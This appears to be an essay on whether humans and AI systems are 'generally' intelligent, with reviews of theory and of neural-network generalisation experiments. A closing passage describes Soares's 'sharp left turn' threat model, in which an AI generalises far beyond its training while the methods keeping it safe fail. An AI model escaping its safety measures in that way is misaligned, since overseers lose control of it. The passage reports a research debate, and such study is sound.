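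She would have had better grounds for predicting religion. McCauley argues that gods and spirits come easily to people because they are like ordinary persons with one or two strange properties. A visitor who saw how readily people think about other minds could have guessed that they would imagine invisible ones. The hunters who tracked the lioness so carefully also relied on bodily sensations as signs. During the night, !Nam!kabe sometimes felt a burning under his armpits and said that the lioness must be near. The others then shouted, banged pots and threw sticks into the dark.

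If the visitor had studied people's minds closely, she could reasonably have predicted that their descendants would learn to do many things no ancestor had done. She would have found it much harder to predict that they would do science, and she would have had almost no basis for saying when they would start.

### Hindsight and the single case

Tracking looks like an obvious forerunner of physics to someone who knows what physics is. Liebenberg describes it using ideas from twentieth-century philosophers of science such as Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. The visitor would not have had these ideas about human science, and might have thought that endurance, patience or knowledge of animals mattered most in tracking. If people had become great astrologers and never developed science, a historian could have traced astrology back to the same hunters, who read meaning into faint signs.

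It is also hard to tell what led to science because only one species does it. If several other species had taken up tracking, language or cooperation, we could check which of them went on to do science. Pinker makes a similar point about the origins of human intelligence, where biologists can't make their usual statistical comparisons because humans are unique. He suggests testing parts of the explanation on smaller differences between other animals, such as whether those that eat meat or live in groups tend to be more intelligent. This could help explain how intelligence evolved, but no other animal does even rudimentary science that we could usefully compare with ours.

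Science may have started only once. Wolpert traces all of it to ancient Greece, beginning with Thales of Miletus, who suggested in about 600 BC that everything was made of water. Liebenberg notes that some historians place its beginnings much earlier, in Mesopotamia. Einstein, asked why China had not developed science as the West had, answered that "the astonishing thing is that these discoveries were made at all". Farming, by contrast, began independently in several parts of the world, which makes it more plausible that people in the right conditions were likely to invent it.

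A single success can still be evidence if people make their predictions beforehand. Suppose one visitor had given humans a 50% chance of developing science and another had given them 1%. The outcome would favour the first by 50 to 1. But everyone who has proposed an explanation of human intelligence already knew the outcome and made sure the explanation fitted it. The question of why humans developed science also arises only because they did.

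It is much easier to test whether people can learn science, because schools all over the world do so every year. Liebenberg reports that Kalahari trackers have taken part in modern research, using handheld computers to record what they find, and that some have co-authored scientific papers.

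## What "general" can mean: broad, universal or merely human

Kalahari trackers who learn to do research have gone far beyond their ancestors' tasks, but that doesn't mean people can learn to do anything. In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

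According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun gave chess as one example, saying people play it badly because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Universal intelligence would be the ability to do well at every possible task, while general intelligence only has to be broad. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from, so the two men agree more than their tone suggests.

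### How good is Magnus Carlsen?

LeCun and three co-authors soon set out the case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They criticise two common reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk and think abstractly. The other is that people can train to become experts in anything from medicine to plumbing. They think both are circular, because anyone who defines generality by what humans can do will find that humans have it.

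Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. Computer programs play far better than he does, and they aren't especially hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They add that people don't notice such limits because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Similarly, each eye has a patch with no light receptors, but hardly anyone notices a hole in what they see.

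The chess example shows that human ability has a ceiling, but not that it is narrow. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework that separates depth, how well a system performs particular tasks, from breadth, how many kinds of task it can perform. Computers beat Carlsen on depth, but that doesn't make people specialists any more than being slower than cars does.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". This is false if it means only the tasks that shaped our evolution, since people learn to read and do calculus, and true by definition if it means any task that evolved abilities can handle. The claim about blind spots is harder to dismiss, because a list of things people have learned can't show how much they have missed.

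### Running a program and finding one

Hassabis bases his argument for human generality on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple rules and has unlimited memory. Some Turing machines can run any program, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper and time. Hassabis describes brains as approximate Turing machines, and holds that such a system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

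Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. They add that it would matter little if brains were, because real people have limited memory, time and attention. Chess shows how much these limits matter. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person working by hand, at one position a minute and without sleep, would need about 380 years to examine that many.

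The Turing argument is also too broad, because it would count a 1980s home computer as generally intelligent, which nobody would. Such a computer could run any program if someone kept adding memory, but that doesn't mean it could find the right one, and learning consists largely of finding it.

No computable learner can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program and reversing its answers, but the program will get every digit wrong, however many it has seen. If a brain works like a Turing machine, there is also a computable sequence whose every digit it would predict wrongly.

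Hassabis could fairly reply that the world isn't arranged to contradict anyone. But he would then be claiming that people can learn the patterns that actually occur, which is a much weaker claim than that they can learn anything computable.

### Generality by degrees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his fellow AI researcher Nate Soares take a middle position in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that human intelligence isn't universal, and also use chess as an example, but they think generality comes in degrees and that humans have far more of it than mice or chess computers. They point out that a peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but neither can do what the other does. People can fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than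 the whale in machines they designed.

Deep Blue played chess but could not play draughts. A later program, AlphaGo, beat the best human players at Go, and a variant of its method broke records in chess and played Atari games. The method was therefore more general than Deep Blue's, although it still couldn't do everyday tasks such as going to the shop for milk.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose judging a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. In their example, two people move to a new town, where Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid traffic, or even plan the streets of another town. The example is a helpful illustration but doesn't provide a way to measure generality, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal theory of it because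 they don't know how to count environments and challenges.

Goldfeder and colleagues also care most about learning. They want AI researchers to aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns. But they don't define "useful", so they too have no way to decide which tasks count.

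### Three switches and a lamp

The choice of tasks matters because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as proof that nothing can be good at everything. The theorem concerns target functions, the rules that give the right answer in each case. If every possible target function is equally likely, all learners do equally well, on average, on cases they haven't seen.

Suppose three switches control a lamp. The switches have eight possible settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible wirings. You try every setting except all up and all down, and find that the lamp is on exactly when the first switch is up. You would naturally expect it to be on when all three are up and off when all three are down. But four wirings fit what you have seen:

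| Lamp with all switches up | Lamp with all switches down | Your correct predictions | Correct predictions if you guess the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 2 | 0 |
| On | On | 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

If all four wirings are equally likely, the obvious prediction is no better than its opposite. This holds whichever settings you try and whatever the lamp does, so every learner gets half the remaining settings right on average.

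David Wolpert, the computer scientist who proved the No Free Lunch theorem in the 1990s, imagines two scientists who choose between learning methods by testing each one on data they have held back (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). One picks the method with the fewest errors and the other picks the method with the most. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

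### A world with patterns

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on whether people are general, because almost all target functions have no pattern to learn. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and the number of possible wirings has 309 digits. For most of those wirings, the shortest description is about as long as a list of what the lamp does in every setting. Failing to predict what such a lamp does in an untried setting doesn't make someone a specialist, just as failing to predict coin tosses doesn't.

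This also undermines the objection that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. The same would be true of any learner, and most of the functions people can't handle are noise.

Learning becomes possible if only some wirings ever occur. Of the 256 ways to wire three switches to the lamp, eight depend on at most one switch. If the lamp always has one of these eight, you can identify which by trying three settings: all switches down, only the first two up, and only the first and third up. Someone who expects simple wirings will then predict the other five settings correctly, while someone who always guesses the opposite will get all five wrong.

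Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are similarly simple, and that neural networks are biased toward simple answers. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The chance that a random string of 0s and 1s has a program even 20 digits shorter than the string is at most about one in 500,000. But Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels in real data sets from many fields.

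They also gave an image-recognition network tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, with each column as one pixel. The network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which made no sense for these tables, but it still performed well. A preference for simple answers was enough to explain almost all of this success. Even untrained language models with random settings tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

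This is good evidence that one learner can handle many subjects without being designed for each. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people usually collect data on questions they expect to be able to answer. They would seldom build a data set about a subject too complicated for any human to see a pattern in.

However, David Wolpert points out that knowing the real world favours some problems over others doesn't tell us which learner to use, because the learner also has to suit the problems that occur. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain when a version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies to searching for the best option. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods do equally well only if scrambling any of those problems gives another problem in the set. Real problems rarely meet this condition.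 For example, shuffling every square metre of a mountain range would leave no slopes to climb.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't master infinitely many tasks because it would have almost no energy for each. But tasks can share a solution. A child who learns to add in columns can do infinitely many sums without learning each separately. How much a finite learner can master therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common.

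### A score for every possible world

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without choosing tasks by hand. They define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which chooses actions based on what has happened so far |
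| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

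The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers and then 58.

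Deep Blue gets a very low score. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, its weight would start with 301 zeros after the decimal point, so even perfect play would add almost nothing. A simple program that remembers which actions paid off would score higher, because it would have some success in many simple environments. It would still fail in an environment that rewards it for doing the opposite of what it did last time, unless it could also remember its previous action. Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly argue that a little more memory can let an animal detect a pattern it would otherwise miss, however much experience it had.

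Legg and Hutter didn't know how well humans would do. They thought people should be able to manage very simple environments, but described the brain as "quite specialised" because so much of it processes information from the human senses.

Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights are also open to criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the definition.

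A more serious problem is that complexity depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with a suitable choice of language, almost any fixed way of behaving can score close to the maximum. The language only has to give a very short description to a world that gives no further reward once an agent behaves in any other way. In such a language, the agent that Legg and Hutter considered perfect can score close to the minimum.

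Such languages are contrived, and the formula may give sensible rankings in ordinary ones. But Leike and Hutter know of no accepted way to decide which languages are natural, so someone still has to choose how much each environment counts, even though the formula includes every computable one.

### Separating breadth from ability

A single score also can't distinguish someone who is fairly good at everything from someone who is brilliant at a few things. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* proposes two measures, both based on a curve showing how often someone succeeds at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is highest when someone solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it.

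Suppose problems range in difficulty from 0 to 10. Ann solves every problem up to 5 and none above it. Bob solves half the problems at every level, perhaps because he can do algebra but not geometry. Cath solves everything up to 1 and nothing else.

| | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 0 |
| Bob | 5 | 5 |
| Cath | 1 | 0 |

Spread measures how far a person's successes depart from the all-or-nothing pattern, and generality is 1 divided by spread. Ann and Bob are equally capable, but Ann is more general. Cath is perfectly general but not very capable.

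Real results also show that capability and generality can differ. In a test of finding missing letters in a series, two computer programs based on arithmetic progressions solved some hard series but failed easy ones with other kinds of pattern. They were quite capable but less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

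These measures depend on how researchers define difficulty. In a comparison of 419 programs that identified species of iris, one kind of program was the most general under one definition of difficulty, and a different kind was under another. The measures also depend on the range of problems tested. Bob would look perfectly general on a test that contained only algebra.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can assess generality in this way without assuming that a single thing called intelligence underlies it. But researchers still need a representative sample of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) therefore treats "human-level intelligence" as a social comparison, not a definition, because human skills reflect the tasks of a particular way of life and vary from person to person.

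Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also think that any way of putting every possible goal and environment on a single scale would be arbitrary. They note that people depend on very particular surroundings, and that most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. But they accept that chess machines are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure. The choice of measure hardly matters when two systems differ in breadth as much as Deep Blue and a person do, but it matters much more when each can do many things that the other can't.

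### Truths beyond human minds

Some philosophers think that humans can never understand certain truths, a view known as cognitive closure. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He points out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one where they have to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Humans are animals too, so there are presumably things they can't understand either.

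Chomsky also argues that abilities and limits have the same source. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Learning works similarly. Someone who expects one switch to control a lamp will learn quickly if it does, but will be slow to discover more complicated wiring.

But a learner that is slow to find some answers may still find them, because it can try simple rules first and move on to complicated ones if they fail. Goldblum and colleagues recommend designing neural networks that can represent a wide variety of answers but prefer simple ones. Chomsky's argument shows that some things must be harder for people than others, but whether any are impossible depends on how rigid human preferences are.

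The British philosopher Colin McGinn applied the idea to consciousness in 1989. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences, but that people can never grasp it. They can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain tissue by examining a brain, but neither method shows them both. He thinks theories that explain what they observe in the tissue will only ever introduce more physical properties of the same kind.

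That last step is the weakest. Scientists have often explained what they observed with ideas that were nothing like it. Einstein, for example, explained the paths of planets by the curvature of space and time, which nobody had ever seen.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to comparing the limits of human understanding with those of animals. He argued that a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas people who fail to understand consciousness at least understand the question. This is a real difference, but people can sometimes ask a question without being able to understand the answer, as children often do.

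Other replies point to instruments, notation and collaboration. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever find out what stars are made of. Within about 25 years, scientists were identifying chemical elements in the Sun from its light. Notation lets people do calculations they could never hold in their heads, and collaboration lets a company build a 747 even though no employee understands every part of it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that intelligence has collective preconditions, such as institutions and ways of passing on knowledge. A limit on one person without tools therefore may not apply to a civilisation.

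These replies show that people have often been wrong about where the limit is, but they don't show that there is no limit. A telescope can't supply a concept that nobody can form. Pencil and paper help more, because a person can check a formal proof of any length one line at a time without seeing why the result is true. People with enough time can therefore know that a result with such a proof is true, even if no human can understand it.

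It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a particular truth is beyond human understanding. A long history of failure might only mean that the problem is difficult, and anyone who understood the missing explanation would have refuted the claim.

### Words and facts

LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about what "general" means. Both think people can learn a wide range of things, and neither thinks people can do well at every computable task in practice. Hassabis calls that range general because it is broad, while LeCun refuses to because it is far from complete. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since researchers who think humans are general may aim only to copy humans. That is a reason to choose the word carefully, but the choice still isn't a question of fact.

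Other parts of the dispute are factual:

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do people learn faster when a task resembles an ancestral one? | Choosing new tasks, and describing how they resemble old ones, before anyone tries them |
| How many useful patterns do people miss? | Giving the same data to other kinds of learner and checking their predictions |
| Does learning many tasks make a system worse at each? | Training systems with equal resources on one task or on many |
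| Are some truths beyond people, even with tools and help? | Solved mysteries can weaken the case, but failures can't prove it |

The evidence on the first question is mixed. People have poor intuitions about knots, even though knots are ancient, but can become excellent at the much newer game of chess. Colour vision and people's untaught sense of physics fit LeCun's view better, since both work well in familiar conditions and fail in unfamiliar ones.

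On the third question, Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI system that folds both proteins and laundry will be worse at folding proteins than a specialist. They note that learning several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but can hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same resources. They accept that a broad system might match the specialist if it developed specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one.

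Choosing between specialists need not take much data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested each of 100 million learning methods on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be a better than 99% chance that its accuracy on new examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. Running the tests would be impractical, but the calculation shows that a system can contain a vast number of specialists and still learn from experience which one to use. Such a system would be general even if each of its parts was narrow, which is roughly how Cosmides and Tooby describe the human mind.

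## Trained networks in controlled tests: when learning reaches beyond the training tasks

Many arguments about human generality would be easier to settle if we could raise two groups of people on different tasks and test both on a new one. Nobody can do this with people, but researchers routinely do it with neural networks. They can choose every example in a network's training data, leave out one kind of task, and test the network on it. If the network fails, they can train another on more varied data and see whether that helps.

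Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to make the correct word more likely. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given that "cat" becomes "tac" and "dog" becomes "god", it will turn "bird" into "drib".

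### How many tasks are enough?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether in-context learning works on tasks that were missing from training. Each task was defined by a hidden set of eight multipliers. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and its answer was the sum of those numbers times their multipliers, plus a little random noise. The network received a series of up to 16 inputs and had to predict the answer to each from the earlier inputs and their answers. The researchers varied the number of multiplier sets in training, up to about a million, and then tested the network on sets it had never encountered.

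They compared it with two ideal strategies. A perfect memoriser knows all the training recipes and assumes that the hidden one is among them. It averages them, giving each a weight of

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The other strategy, ridge regression, allows for any recipe and works out the multipliers from the examples. For a recipe with only one multiplier, its estimate is

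(sum of input × answer) / (sum of squared inputs + σ²)

Suppose the training tasks were "multiply by −1" and "multiply by 1", and the new task is "multiply by 2". The first example has input 1 and answer 2. After seeing it, the memoriser assigns odds of about nine million to one to "multiply by 1" over "multiply by −1", and it will keep multiplying by 1 however many more examples it gets. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier as 1.6 after one such example and 1.95 after ten.

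No method does better than the memoriser on the training recipes, so training pushes a network to become one. Networks trained on up to about 64 recipes did become memorisers, doing as well as possible on familiar recipes and badly on new ones. As the number of recipes grew beyond that, the networks moved gradually towards ridge regression.

With 16,384 recipes, extra practice on the same recipes made the network more like the memoriser, but somewhere between there and 32,768 recipes it began to have the opposite effect. With 32,768, extra practice made the network more like ridge regression, and it solved new recipes about as well as possible. The memoriser would still have made fewer errors on the training recipes, so the network had an inductive bias towards the general solution, which nobody had deliberately built in.

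Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was relying on blurred memories of its training recipes. They blurred the ideal memoriser's recipes by whatever amount most improved its performance on new ones, and the network still did better. The network also hadn't simply been trained on recipes close to every possible one. When the researchers increased the number of multipliers from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, while the range of possible recipes grew exponentially.

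A smaller network needed only 2,048 to 4,096 recipes to reach the threshold. This is a problem for explaining human generality by capacity alone, as Cantlon and Piantadosi do, because a larger network can memorise more before it has to find a rule. But capacity also helped: the researchers needed a bigger network to match ridge regression with 32 multipliers.

Later experiments have found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for several kinds of task, including one about drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives two reasons for the shift. The first is that memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the general solution develops at about the same speed regardless, so with enough tasks the network generalises before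 it memorises. The second is that the network can memorise only a limited number of separate tasks.

The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents tasks as points on a sphere, with the training tasks all within a certain angle of one pole and the test tasks close to the opposite pole. Networks began to solve the test tasks when the training area extended about 120 degrees from its pole. On a globe, this would be like training everywhere north of 30 degrees south and then succeeding near the South Pole.

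These are clear cases of learning that extends beyond the training tasks, but the tasks were new only in a narrow sense. Every recipe gave the network the same general task of finding a set of multipliers.

### Going further from the training tasks

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, varied how much the test differed from training. They trained networks only on tasks built from two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The networks had to apply two operations in a row and write out both the intermediate step and the answer.

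| Combinations in training | Test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the test | The same combination | 100% |
| Every combination except one | The missing combination | 0.01% |
| One operation, twice | That operation and a new one | 0% |
| One operation, twice | The new operation, twice | 0% |

The steps the network wrote did not reliably show how it reached its answers. When the test reversed the order in which a network had practised the two operations, it always got the intermediate step wrong but the answer right, because the order does not affect the result. When the combination missing from training was one operation applied twice, the network wrote the correct steps but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

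That conclusion is too broad for this experiment. The networks had practised at most three combinations of two operations, and Raventós and colleagues had found that networks trained on so little variety behave like memorisers. The failure was also easy to repair, since the networks quickly learned the new task when about 15 in every 100,000 training examples were of that kind. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the puzzles, though both are small by the standards of late 2026.

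Zhao and colleagues also prove that a network's average error in the test can't exceed

(error in training) + 2 × B × (distance between training and test) + (an allowance for limited data)

where B is the largest possible error and the distance runs from 0 to 1. This sets a ceiling on the error, but it doesn't show that the error must rise with distance. Once the distance reaches a half, the formula allows any error at all. Measured by which recipes occurred, the distance in the regression experiment was 1, and networks with enough variety still did almost perfectly. What matters is whether the new tasks share a solution with the old ones, which this kind of distance doesn't measure.

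The mathematics benchmark of Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, comes closer to measuring that. It separates three ways in which a problem can go beyond practice:

| What is new | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Counting the rectangles that an octagon's sides and diagonals form | The same for a twelve-sided shape |
| Combination | Finding the largest common factor of two numbers, and separately solving polynomial equations | Finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
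| Strategy | Counting possible words case by case | A problem where counting by cases is hopelessly slow |

In the last of these, a solver might have to count the five-letter words that use only *a*, *b* and *c*, with four copies of each letter available. Going through the cases is tedious. It is quicker to count all 3^5 = 243 possible words and subtract the three that would need five copies of a letter, which leaves 240.

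Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 1,000 practice problems at a time. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. Geometry improved by 31 points at the practised difficulty but only 8 on harder problems. The model often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually gained little or nothing on problems that needed both. The best pairs of skills improved by 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

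New strategies hardly appeared. In one set of matrix problems, the model's score on those that called for an unfamiliar method fell from 70% to 40% after it practised the usual method.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with how mathematicians combine skills, citing Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A fairer comparison would be with a pupil who has just done a thousand exercises of one type, since many pupils would also keep using the method they had practised.

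The benchmark also tested four leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. They did well on easy versions of the problems and fell to near zero on the hardest. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so those scores don't describe current systems. As matrix problems became harder, DeepSeek-R1 got its arithmetic right more often, but the share of its written reasoning that consisted of calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and guesses took its place. It could carry out the steps that the harder problems needed but often didn't.

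### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If practice with rewards rarely produces new strategies, perhaps it only makes a model better at using what pretraining gave it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a chance *p* of solving a problem will solve it at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises one chance to 90% but lowers the other to zero:

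| | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but there is a problem that it can no longer solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. Their mathematics tests used versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the largest original model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read an original model's working on 25 hard problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

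They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods then in use made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

However, this is a generous standard for the original models. We wouldn't normally say that a student can solve a problem if she gets it right once in 256 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right. Making rare successes reliable can also let a model solve new problems. If a solution has five steps and the original model has a 10% chance of getting each right, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on other problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model will succeed 59% of the time.

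This depends on whether models can join the steps together, and results from 2026 are mixed. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems made by linking two existing ones raised scores on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, and Yue and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning raises averages.

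*Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had already studied worked examples of two-part chains. If it had studied only the separate parts, reinforcement learning didn't help at all, even though the model could do every part. This conflicts with earlier research by Yuan and colleagues, which found that models that already had each skill could learn to combine them through reinforcement learning.

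The type of task also seems to matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to look things up. On mathematics that needed no searching, reinforcement learning made no difference to what the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When the model had to use the result of one search to choose the next, reinforcement learning let it solve a net four more problems, whereas learning to imitate expert solutions to the same problems left it solving a net four fewer. These numbers are small, but they suggest that practice can extend the range of problems a model can solve when a task has several stages.

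Most of these results make sense given how reinforcement learning works. A model that never succeeds never earns a reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already produces good answers often enough. Two-part examples may have helped by raising the chance of success on a longer chain from almost zero to low.

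Wallace and Wright had a similar disagreement about the forager's brain, but with networks, researchers can at least measure how often an ability appears before anyone trains it.

### What corresponds to the genome?

To apply any of this to people, we need to know which part of a network's training corresponds to evolution. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a model a useful starting point, much as evolution enables a zebra to run minutes after birth. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution therefore provides a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining provides much of the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that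 pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds general methods such as in-context learning. He thinks models might cope better with unfamiliar material if they remembered fewer facts.

There are at least two reasonable ways to match the parts:

| In humans | If pretraining is like evolution | If pretraining is like education |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The weights after pretraining | The network's design and training method |
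| Lifetime learning | In-context learning and reinforcement learning | Pretraining and everything after it |
| Culture | Text in the model's input, and lessons from other models | The text used in pretraining, and lessons from other models |

Patel leans towards comparing in-context learning with lifetime learning, and notes that a model retains far more from each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input than from each token in its training. He estimates that Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in its weights for each pretraining token, but holds 320 kilobytes for each token in its current input, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the input to working memory. Working memory is short-lived, which is a weakness in Patel's comparison with lifetime learning.

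The choice of analogy affects what counts as a new task. If pretraining is like evolution, a model that writes a good legal argument after pretraining on millions of legal documents is doing an ancestral task. If pretraining is like education, the model is more like a lawyer who has been to law school. Either way, its success is poor evidence that it can go beyond its training distribution. The education column fits people better, because a forager's genome encoded no knowledge of law.

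### Was the human leap a special case?

Some AI researchers have used human evolution to predict how AI will develop. Nate Soares expects an AI to eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific practice, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. He calls this the sharp left turn, and fears that the methods that had kept the AI safe would fail at the same time.

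In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributed the human leap to a special cause, the ability to pass on learning through culture. A brain learns much faster than a species evolves. If it makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope calculated that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what humans learned, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution.

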